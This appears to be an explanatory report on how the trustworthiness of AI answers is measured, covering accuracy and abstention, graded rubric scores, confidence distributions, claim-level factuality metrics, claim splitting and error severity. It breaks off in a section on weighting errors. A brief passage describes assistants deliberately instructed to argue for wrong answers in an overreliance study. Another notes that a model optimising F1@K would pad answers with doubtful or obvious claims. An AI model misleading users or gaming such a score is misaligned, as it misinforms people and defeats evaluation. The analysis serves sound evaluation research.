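# Measuring how far AI answers can be trusted: graded scores and human verification

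## What a score between 0 and 1 can mean

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in fluent text that reads much the same whether it is right or wrong. Most research on how far people can rely on that text reports numbers between 0 and 1, often as percentages. Such a number can be the share of test questions that a model answers correctly, the share of statements in an answer that are correct, or the probability that an answer is right. A score of 0.8 can therefore mean that an answer has an 80% chance of being entirely correct, or that a fifth of its statements are wrong. For some users, only the first kind of answer is useful.

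### Producing an answer and checking it

A language model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it knows, the system uses those probabilities to select one token and adds it to the text, and the longer text becomes the input for the next step. The probabilities concern which token comes next, but they also carry some information about truth. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that on multiple-choice questions, the probability a model assigns to its chosen option tracks reasonably well how often that option is right. But a sentence can be a very likely continuation and still be false, and no step in the loop compares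 it with an outside source unless a developer connects the model to a search engine or some other tool.

A *claim* is a single statement within an answer that a person can check on its own. "Canberra is the capital of Australia and has two million inhabitants" makes two claims, one true and one false. In *human verification*, a person looks up or works out the facts to decide whether an answer, or part of it, is correct. The result is a *verdict*, which can be a yes or no or a grade, and can be mistaken.

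Verification takes time, so test designers usually do it once and save the result as a *reference answer*. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of professional work in investment banking, law and management consulting, experts wrote a model solution to each task. They also wrote a rubric, a list of one to ten short statements that a grader marks true or false for each submission. The grader is often an *automatic judge*, a language model that grades in place of a person. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether answers to trivia questions meant the same as the reference answers. On the 336 questions that people also scored, its verdicts matched theirs 97% of the time.

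That is an easy case for a judge, since the typical answer was two words long and the judge was given the correct answer. Other judges are given less. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday computer tasks, the judge gets the rubric but not the reference answer. In the tests for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the judge had web access and looked for factual errors. A verdict of "wrong" can therefore be based on quite different evidence in different tests.

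### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the user, while trustworthiness is a property of the answer or of the system that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry makes this distinction for people. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) applies it to AI and notes that each can occur without the other, since people may trust a system that does not deserve it or refuse to trust an opaque one that does.

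Philosophers disagree about what trustworthiness requires beyond competence. On one influential view, it requires acting from goodwill, which is why a friend can betray us but an alarm clock can't. By that standard, people rely on a chatbot but don't trust it. Scores can be used without settling this dispute because they measure only competence. But trust is also usually specific, in that we trust someone to do a particular thing. A trustworthiness score likewise applies to a system on a certain kind of question, so a good score on trivia is no evidence of how well the system answers questions about tax law.

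Researchers use the term *calibrated trust* when a user's confidence in a system matches what the system can do. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) takes the term from the work of Lee and See. Overtrust is more confidence than the system warrants, and undertrust is less. Several experiments suggest that users' trust is not reliably calibrated, so surveying them would be a bad way to find out how good a system is.

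Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned after each conversation whether their final answer was correct, they came to follow the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. The researchers deliberately used hard questions. In a preliminary test, people choosing between two options got 47% of them right, slightly below chance, so participants, like many people who ask a chatbot a question, had little knowledge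 of their own to check the advice against.

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, gave 917 people questions about online videos. One group had an assistant that answered correctly for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible wrong answers in the third. Among those who did not watch the relevant passage themselves, accuracy in that round fell to about 20%. Confidence hardly changed, averaging around 4.5 on a five-point scale whether or not people had an assistant, and whether or not its answers were correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust *justified* when good evidence supports it and *well-grounded* when its object really is trustworthy. A participant who had checked the assistant's answers against the videos in the first two rounds had justified trust in the third, but that trust was not well-grounded.

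Trust also depends on things unrelated to correctness. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Measuring trustworthiness therefore requires someone to check the answers, and what the score means depends a good deal on how those verdicts are converted into a number.

### What a right-or-wrong label leaves out

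The simplest such number is accuracy, the share of questions for which the verdict is "right". A wrong answer and a missing answer lower it equally. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives figures for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. Their accuracy was similar, but o4-mini answered nearly every question and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% (*abstention*) and got 26% wrong. Among the questions each model answered, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 46%.

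Longer answers and tasks with many steps add a middle ground between right and wrong. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for a user, reports two numbers side by side. Let $s_r$ be 1 if the work meets rubric item $r$ and 0 if it does not, and let the weights $w_r$ of the $N$ items add up to 1. Then

$$\text{rubric score} = \sum_{r=1}^{N} w_r\, s_r, \qquad \text{perfect} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every } s_r = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

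Work that meets nine of ten equally weighted items gets a rubric score of 0.9 and a "perfect" score of 0. *ShellBench* counts an ambiguous verdict as not passing. Under that rule, work that meets nine items gets the same two scores if the judge is undecided on the tenth.

An average graded score also doesn't show how well an agent did on the tasks it failed. *iOSWorld* (2026), a similar test on phones, found average rubric scores from 29% to 81%, depending on the model, and concluded that the best agents meet most criteria even on tasks they fail. That may be true, but establishing it requires the pass rate as well as the average. An agent that completed 62% of the tasks perfectly and met half the criteria on the rest would also average 81%. If it completed more tasks perfectly, it would have to meet fewer than half the criteria on the rest to get the same average.

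Whether a score counts individual claims or whole responses matters as much as how they are graded. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety-testing document published with that model, reports results on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response.

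A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose errors occur independently. A response with five claims, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, contains at least one error with probability $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$. If the error rate falls to 6% per claim but the response grows to eight claims, the probability is $1 - 0.94^8 \approx 39\%$, so a large drop in the error rate per claim barely changes the chance that a response contains an error.

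Longer answers can raise a graded score. HealthBench is a set of health conversations that OpenAI grades against rubrics, and a longer answer has more opportunities to meet a criterion, so the company deducts points for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's score on the professional version drops from 68.2 out of 100 to 64.7, because its answers average 3,185 characters and the deduction starts at 2,000. The card also uses a hallucination rate that counts every response with at least one error against the model, so longer answers make the rate worse, other things being equal. A wordier model could therefore score better on the card's health test and worse on its hallucination rate, even if its claims were true just as often.

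### Two readings of one score

The numbers so far have come from verdicts, but a system can also attach a number, called a *confidence score*, to an answer before anyone checks it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* that a single score for a long answer is ambiguous. A score of 0.8 may mean "80% confident that the answer is completely correct" or "fully confident that the answer is 80% correct".

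A score of 0.8 can express confidence that the whole answer is correct. This is a *chance of correctness*, the probability that the answer is right when every answer counts as either right or wrong. The score can also be a *degree of correctness*, which is how much of the answer is right on a scale from 0 to 1. A chance of 0.8 doesn't show how wrong the answer would be in the other 20% of cases, when it could have one wrong date or be false throughout. A degree of 0.8 doesn't indicate how sure anyone is of that figure.

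Huang and colleagues propose to replace the single score with a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible degree of correctness. Each entry then has the form "x% confident that this answer is y% correct". They treat the correctness of the answer in the same manner, so that there are two distributions for every answer:

$$P_C(s) = \text{the model's confidence that the answer is } s \text{ correct}$$

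$$P_T(s) = \text{the probability, according to an evaluator, that the answer is } s \text{ correct}$$

In principle, $s$ can be any value from 0 to 1. In practice, it takes one of a few values, such as grades of 0 to 5 rescaled to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, because people judge more accurately with discrete ratings. The *expected correctness* $E = \sum_s s\,P(s)$ is the average of these values, each weighted by its probability.

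If a model assigns an answer a 40% probability of being fully correct, 30% of scoring 0.8 for correctness, 20% of scoring 0.6 and 10% of scoring 0.4, the expected correctness is 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.8. The distribution also gives a 60% chance that the answer contains some error and a 10% chance that most of it is wrong.

Both readings of a single score are special cases of a probability distribution over grades. "80% confident that it is completely correct" puts 0.8 at grade 1 and requires an assumption about where the remaining 0.2 goes. "Fully confident that it is 80% correct" puts all the probability at grade 0.8. Huang and colleagues used both as baselines in their experiments. For one baseline, they asked the model several times whether its answer was true, then placed the share of "true" replies at grade 1 and the rest at grade 0. For another, they compared the answer with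 alternative answers by the same model, averaged the similarities and put all the probability on that average.

The spread in $P_T$ has a different source from the spread in $P_C$. A model's confidence may spread over several grades because it is uncertain about the facts, and looking them up would settle the matter. $P_T$ spreads because evaluators disagree about what grade an answer deserves when relevance, coherence, clarity and completeness count alongside facts. Looking up more facts may not resolve that disagreement. So a grade of 0.8 on such a scale does not have to mean that a fifth of the claims are false, since all of them may be true and the answer incomplete. For three of the four data sets in the study, the evaluator was GPT-4, so "correctness" there meant the verdict of an automatic judge. The framework accepts any evaluator, including a person who checks claims one by one,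 and the degree of correctness can then be the share of claims found to be true.

Confidence scores are well *calibrated* when they agree with the verdicts, meaning that the two distributions match across many answers. Huang and colleagues also offer metrics for this. If verdicts are yes or no, 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should prove right. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (2025) notes that measures of a similar notion for graded outcomes still need work.

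### Two answers with the same average

A small example shows how much can hide behind equal scores. Answer A consists of one claim, which has an 80% chance of being right. Answer B consists of ten claims, of which exactly eight are right, though the user does not know which eight. Write $D$ for the degree of correctness, here the share of claims that are right. For A, $D$ is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. For B, $D$ is 0.8 for certain. The expected correctness is

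$$E[D_A] = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8, \qquad E[D_B] = 1 \times 0.8 = 0.8.$$

A user whose loss is proportional to the share of errors, $c\,(1-D)$ for some constant $c$, has an expected loss of $0.2c$ with either answer and so has no reason to prefer one. If the loss instead grows with the number of false claims, the answers differ, because the expected number is 0.2 in A and two in B. They also differ for a user who needs every claim to be right, for instance because the claims are settings for a machine that will not start if any one of them is wrong. That user succeeds 80% of the time with A and never with B.

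B is the safer answer for some users. A user who needs at least 70% of the claims to be right always succeeds with B and fails one time in five with A. B is also better for a user whose loss grows faster than the share of wrong claims. For example, if the loss is the square of that share, the expected loss is 0.2 for A and 0.04 for B.

A third answer, C, makes ten claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. This is closer to the usual case, since real answers with many claims seldom come with a guarantee that exactly eight out of ten are right.

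| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected correctness | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance that everything is right | 0.80 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Chance that at least 70% is right | 0.80 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Expected square of the share of errors | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.056 |

The figure of 0.11 is $0.8^{10}$, which assumes that the ten claims are independent. If all ten instead depended on a single number that had an 80% chance of being right, and were true exactly when that number was right, the whole answer would be right 80% of the time. A model whose claims are 80% accurate in answers of ten claims may produce flawless answers anywhere from 0% to 80% of the time. Narrowing that range requires knowing how the errors cluster, so the verdicts have to be kept grouped by answer rather than pooled.

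### When an average is enough

An average is enough in two situations. The first is when the user's loss is a linear function of the degree of correctness, $D$. Since $E[a + bD] = a + b\,E[D]$ for any constants $a$ and $b$, two answers with the same expected correctness then have the same expected loss, whatever their distributions. A company is roughly in this position if it compares two models over a million casual questions and cares only about what fraction of the material its customers receive is false. The second situation is when the answer can only be right or wrong. Then $D$ is either 0 or 1, and its average is the chance of correctness, which determines the entire distribution. This is why a single score was enough for so long on tests with one-word answers, and why the ambiguity appeared when models began to write paragraphs.

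Outside these situations, the average can rank answers in the wrong order for the person using them. The user with the machine needs the probability that $D = 1$, and the tolerant user needs the probability that $D$ is at least 0.7. One number is enough for each of them if it is the right one for their threshold. The whole distribution is necessary when the loss is nonlinear in some other way, or when the publisher of the score does not know who will use it and for what.

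Huang and colleagues turn the threshold idea into a rule for abstention. A user sets a required degree of correctness $\tau_s$ and a required confidence $\tau_c$, and the system answers only if

$$\sum_{s \ge \tau_s} P_C(s) \ge \tau_c.$$

If the distributions for A and B are accurate, only B meets a requirement of 90% confidence that at least 0.8 of the answer is right. If the requirement is instead 75% confidence that everything is right, only A meets it. A cutoff on expected correctness can't separate the two answers, because both score 0.8. *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), a system for grading short exam answers, also uses a probability for each permissible grade, and passes cases to a human grader when its confidence is low.

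A distribution is harder to estimate and check than an average, because each grade needs enough verdicts of its own. Even an accurate distribution leaves out some things a user may care about. *Severity* is how much harm or distortion an error causes. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, an attempt fails if it misses a single "crux" or "critical" requirement, but missing "minor" ones cannot make it fail. *Repeatability* is how often a system succeeds when given the same task again. Checking one answer, however carefully, cannot reveal this, because the next run may select different tokens.

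## How much of an answer is right, and how bad the errors are

An answer can only be "80% correct" if there is something to count. For answers longer than a sentence or two, researchers often split the answer into claims, check each claim against a source of evidence, and report the share that the source supports. A language model usually does both the splitting and the checking, because having people do it is slow and expensive.

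### Counting supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined the score of an answer $y$ as

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of claims in the answer, $|A_y|$ is the number of claims and $C$ is the source. The term after the sum sign is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the requests the model does not decline.

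The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and freelancers corrected it. Other freelancers then labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. The work cost about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but it still makes sense to count claims rather than sentences, because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported information, as 40% of ChatGPT's did.

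The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the same three assumptions. A claim marked "unsupported" is not necessarily false. When Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, five were subjective, three were labelling mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent. Another seven were claims that Wikipedia ought to have mentioned if they were true, but didn't.

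The published label shares imply that irrelevant claims count as failures in the human scores. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to roughly 85%, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same ratio under another name, faithfulness. It is the number of claims in an answer that a given set of documents supports, divided by all claims in the answer. An answer that repeats a mistake from those documents can still get a perfect score.

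### Adding completeness

The share of supported claims is a kind of *precision*, and a model can get high precision by writing very little. A one-sentence biography scores 1 if all its claims are supported. Penalising this requires also measuring *recall*, the share of what the answer should contain that it does contain. Recall is difficult to measure because nobody has a complete list of what belongs in a long answer.

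SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, gets around this with a target number of facts, $K$. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes the procedure, a language model splits the answer into individual facts, searches the web for each, and judges whether the results support it. If $S$ of $T$ claims have support, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}.$$

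F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is nearer to the lower of the two. If an answer makes 20 claims and 17 have support, precision is 17/20 = 0.85. With $K = 64$, recall is 17/64 ≈ 0.27 and F1@K is about 0.40.

When $S$ is no greater than $K$, the formula simplifies to $F1@K = 2S/(T+K)$, so a larger $K$ lowers the score. The same answer scores 0.85 with $K = 20$ but 0.17 with $K = 178$. Wei and colleagues reported results for $K = 64$ and $K = 178$, the median and maximum number of facts in the answers they had collected.

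The simplified formula also shows when adding a claim raises the score. One more claim with probability $p$ of being supported raises expected precision only if $p$ is above 0.85, the current precision. It raises expected F1@K whenever $p$ is above $S/(T+K)$, here about 0.20. A model that maximised F1@64 would therefore add even claims that were wrong almost four times out of five. Adding 20 obvious truths would also raise precision from 0.85 to 0.925 and F1@64 from 0.40 to 0.71, although the reader would learn nothing from them. *Core* (2024) found that common precision metrics often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text, and proposed a filter that selects informative claims before scoring.

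A target based on what models happen to write is hard to defend. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call it brittle, because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. Newer metrics compare the answer with an actual list. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) keeps F1@K but measures recall against the facts in a stored reference answer. Jafari and colleagues build the list from documents that they retrieve for each question. A judge model rates every fact $k$ from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, they combine them into an importance $i_k = \alpha \tilde r_k + \beta \tilde s_k$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two. Recall is then

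$$R^w = \frac{\sum_k i_k\, \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer covers fact } k]}{\sum_k i_k}.$$

This drops the assumption that all facts matter equally, but relies on a model to determine which ones matter. For prompts from LongFact, the collection that came with SAFE, the retrieved lists also contained far fewer facts, an average of 7.4 compared with SAFE's target of 64.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. Their results support this for biographies, where all six models had lower recall (3% to 11%) than precision (6% to 14%). But on LongFact, three of the six had higher recall than precision.

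### Scores that depend on the scorer

Several metrics that followed SAFE also split an answer into parts and check them. VeriScore skips statements that nobody could verify, such as opinions. FaStFact saves searches by first checking whether the model is confident about a claim, and VeriFact adds context to claims that make no sense on their own.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test of such scores in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They applied each of five published methods for training models to be more factual to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and scored the results with VeriScore. Before this training, the model made 27.6 claims per biography, of which web searches supported 12.0. Its average precision was 0.35 and its average F1@20 was 0.37. None of the five methods improved the results substantially. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024,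 so these scores are weak evidence of how the best current systems perform, but the researchers also varied the scoring, and those findings apply to newer models too.

The choice of evidence had the largest effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. The difference in evidence may explain much of the gap between the 35% precision they found for a Llama model on biographies and the 8% that Jafari and colleagues found for the same model using Wikipedia passages. The comparison is rough because the two studies also used different sets of people.

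Other choices mattered too:

- Changing the group of models whose median sets $K$ moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.
- Removing claims that had support but did not address the request lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions.
- Running the claim splitter twice on the same answer gave identical lists less than half the time.

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts, to check which way the errors go. They judged that 24 were not claims. They agreed with each other on 78% of the labels, and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so the precision figures are more likely too low than too high. The relevance filter had a similar bias. It was correct on 99% of the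 claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops in precision are upper limits.

### What counts as one claim

Even with perfect evidence and perfect judges, the score would depend on how the splitter divides the text. In the earlier answer, 17 of 20 claims were supported, a precision of 0.85. If the three false claims form one sentence and the splitter leaves it whole, the same text, with the same errors, has 18 claims and a precision of 17/18 ≈ 0.94.

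Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, give the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. Splitting the sentence finely gives four claims, that he was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic, and two of them are true. Splitting it more coarsely gives "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic". Both are false, so the score drops from 50% to 0%.

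To measure the effect, the researchers applied six splitting methods to biographies of 500 people written by 12 models. The coarsest method produced 20.0 claims per biography that were actually in the text, and the finest produced 42.3. The same biographies got different FActScores depending on the method. The finest method gave lower scores than most of the others, so a finer split does not necessarily raise a model's score.

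Some of the variation comes from mistakes. One method, based on grammatical analysis, turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support. Good splitters rarely produce such claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found only one that misreported the answer, along with three omissions. But the same sentence can be split faithfully and completely in more than one way. For example, "He died on April 29, 1980" can count as one claim or as three.

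Overlapping claims cause a similar problem. If a splitter lists "Nash earned a degree", "Nash earned a degree in mathematics" and "Nash earned a degree in mathematics in 1948", one mistake about the degree makes all three claims false. *DecMetrics* (2025) therefore calls for claims that are distinct as well as complete and faithful to the text.

In *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting compound claims before checking them raised an automatic fact-checker's accuracy on all five test sets. The gain ranged from 0.2 points, where the claims were already simple, to 25.8 points on complex scientific claims. But reaching a single verdict on a compound claim requires combining the verdicts on its parts, and there is more than one way to do that. *CREDENCE* describes a majority vote in one place and, in another, a stricter rule by which a single refuted part refutes the whole. If two parts are true and one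 is false, the majority vote supports the claim and the strict rule refutes it. *DeepFact* (2026) uses the strict rule when it converts verdicts on claims into verdicts on sentences.

### Truthlikeness and the choice of language

Philosophers worked on this problem long before language models existed. Karl Popper tried to define what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. This closeness is now called *truthlikeness* or verisimilitude. After his definition failed, some philosophers proposed counting errors. David Miller objected in the 1970s that the count depends on the language the theories are written in.

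In Miller's example, the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A is "not hot, rainy, windy", which has one error, and forecast B is "not hot, not rainy, not windy", which has three. A second language replaces "rainy" and "windy" with two new words. The weather is *Minnesotan* if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and *Arizonan* if it is both hot and windy or neither. Each description below has an exact equivalent in the other language.

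| | In terms of hot, rainy, windy | Errors | In terms of hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | – | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | – |
| Forecast A | not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Forecast B | not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The ranking has reversed, even though each forecast contains three separate claims in both languages. This problem is harder to fix than the merged sentence, because a rule that splits every claim as finely as possible would not solve it.

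Many philosophers reply that the two languages are not equal, because "rainy" names a real feature of the weather and "Minnesotan" is an artificial compound. Miller answers that the definitions work in both directions. Someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "either hot and Minnesotan or neither", and would find "rainy" artificial. Logic alone can't settle which words are basic, so the philosophers need an argument from science or metaphysics that some properties are more fundamental than others. Wanner and colleagues in effect side with these philosophers. Their most fine-grained method follows Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, according to which the simplest facts are that a thing has a property or that two things stand in a relation. They also treat the score from the best splitting method as the best estimate of a text's "true" precision.

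Ilkka Niiniluoto developed another reply, which accepts that truthlikeness is relative to what the inquirer wants to know. A farmer who asks whether it will rain has already chosen the vocabulary, and forecast A answers that question correctly while B does not. This reply seems more useful for AI answers. A splitter is unlikely to produce claims about Minnesotan weather, and even a crude one will often treat two models alike when they write in a similar style. The comparison becomes unreliable when their styles differ, or when a developer trains a model on the score. If the user's purpose determines the units, it makes sense to write them down before anyone sees an answer.

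### Points, tests and constraints

A rubric does this. HealthBench, the set of health conversations from OpenAI, is the best-known case. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians helped to write its criteria. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score for the answer is

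$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}.$$

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about medication, 3 for plain language, and −8 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that asks about medication in plain language but does nothing else scores 8/18 ≈ 0.44. An answer that earns all the positive points but also recommends the unsafe dose scores 10/18 ≈ 0.56. Whether the second answer is better depends on the patient and the dose, but these fixed points always rank it higher.

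Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Perfect agreement would score 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, and the physicians did not do clearly better when OpenAI scored each of them against the others. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven themes the conversations cover.

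Graders can give partial credit for code and instruction-following without a judge. A program that passes 18 of 20 automated tests can score 0.9, and a text that meets three of four checkable constraints, such as a word limit, can score 0.75. IFEval, a test of such constraints that Google researchers published in 2023, reports both the share of instructions that a model followed and the share of prompts for which it followed every instruction. Automated checks remove most disagreement over verdicts, but the units are still arbitrary. If a programmer wrote 15 tests for one feature and one test for another, the first feature counts 15 times as much, regardless of its importance to the user.

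### Grading the errors

Counting false claims treats a wrong middle name the same as an invented court ruling. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tried to measure how much worse some errors are than others. Wang put 10,000 factual questions from eight fields to 21 open-weight models (models anyone can download). Two other models compared each response with a reference answer and graded its errors from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong middle name gets 1, a wrong country of origin 2, an answer built around a wrong central claim 3, and a largely invented answer 4.

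The name comes from seismology. Small earthquakes are common and large ones rare, and the Gutenberg–Richter law describes how fast the numbers fall. Wang applies it to errors:

$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - b\,m.$$

$N(M \ge m)$ is the number of errors of severity $m$ or more, $a$ reflects the total number of errors, and $b$ is the slope, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. If $b$ is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each additional point of severity. If $b$ is 0.6, they become about four times rarer. Wang calls a model's errors heavy-tailed when their numbers fall more slowly than an exponential curve, and reports that an exponential was the best fit for only 4 of the 21 models. The usual mathematical meaning of "heavy-tailed" concerns values without an upper limit, so it can't apply to a severity scale that stops at 4.

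Among the 210 possible pairs of models, Wang found 31 with similar error rates but clearly different slopes using the judges' scores, and 85 using what the paper calls human-consensus scores. The main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both made errors on 58.6% of questions but had slopes of 0.66 and 1.12. The paper's table of expected errors gives both models the same rate of major errors (severity 3 or more), about 4,260 per million questions, although the slopes seem to imply that DeepSeek-V3.2 makes far more of the worst errors. In the full results, the fitted line for DeepSeek-V3.2 starts at severity 0.5 and the one for Ministral-14B at 2.5, so the two slopes describe different parts of the scale. Larger models had smaller slopes under the default method but larger slopes when Wang started every line at severity 1.5.

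The plain counts are easier to interpret than the slopes and support the general point better. Llama-3.2-3B made errors on fewer questions than Qwen3-Next-80B (45% versus 59%), but it made far more major errors, about 52,900 per million questions versus about 3,250. Qwen is the better choice for a user who can tolerate small slips but not fabrications.

These counts come from automatic judges, which grade more harshly than people. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges flagged every answer that a human expert considered severe (2.5 or more), but they flagged about five times as many as the expert did. That ratio is very uncertain, because the published rates imply that the expert flagged only 2 answers and the judges 11. In a larger check of 340 answers to which the judges had given exactly 2, an expert thought that 114 deserved 0 or 0.5. Some of these were correct answers with many caveats,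 and others had only rounded a number.

Harsh judges would barely affect a ranking if they were equally harsh to all models. The share of these overcalls ranged from 15% to 55% between models, but with 20 answers per model, chance alone would produce a spread about that wide. Uneven harshness probably can't explain the sixteenfold gap between Llama and Qwen, but it might explain smaller gaps.

### Harm from what an answer leaves out

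Severity on Wang's scale measures how badly an answer misleads. In medicine, an answer can do harm even if everything it says is true, by failing to mention an urgent test. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around this possibility, with 100 cases based on real questions from physicians to specialists at Stanford and 1,000 variants that change irrelevant details. For each case, the team listed actions that a physician might plausibly take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9.

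A rating of 7 or more means that the answer should recommend the action, so leaving it out is a *harm of omission*. A rating of 3 or less means that it should not, and recommending it is a *harm of commission*. Ratings from 4 to 6 are uncertain. The distance from the middle of the scale gives the severity:

| Rating | If the answer recommends the action | If the answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
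| 9 | appropriate | severe harm |
| 8 | appropriate | moderate harm |
| 7 | appropriate | mild harm |
| 4–6 | uncertain | uncertain |
| 3 | mild harm | appropriate |
| 2 | moderate harm | appropriate |
| 1 | severe harm | appropriate |

The main score is a severity-weighted F1, in which mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has three appropriate actions, one of each weight. An answer that includes only the mild and moderate ones covers two thirds of the actions, but its weighted recall is 9/33 ≈ 0.27. An answer that includes only the severe one has a weighted recall of 24/33 ≈ 0.73. If this second answer also recommends an inappropriate action of moderate severity, its weighted precision is 24/32 = 0.75 and its F1 is about 0.74. An action the answer addresses only partly, such as the right drug at the wrong dose, earns half credit.

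Across 20 language models and four medical search tools, the share of cases with potentially severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and a metric that checks only the claims an answer makes would not detect any of these omissions. The test is strict about omissions and often counts an action as missing when the answer implies it without stating it. Wu and colleagues also note that the ratings measure potential harm on selected cases, and that real patients have physicians who may notice the gaps.

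The automatic grader agreed with the physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another. On 1,410 labels, the grader's agreement with the physicians had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians' kappa with one another was 0.78. These labels concern whether an answer includes an action, which is easier to judge than how harmful omitting the action would be.

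The team reports that 95.5% of the harm ratings were concordant, but this counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action as agreement. If the answer omits that action, those ratings correspond to mild, moderate and severe harm, with weights from 1 to 24. The team limits the effect of these differences by counting a harm as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise lowering it to moderate.

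### Who sets the weights

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Two hypothetical models each answer 1,000 questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mild errors | 60 | 110 |
| Moderate errors | 12 | 9 |
| Severe errors | 8 | 1 |
| All errors, unweighted | 80 | 120 |
| Total with weights 1, 2, 3 | 108 | 131 |
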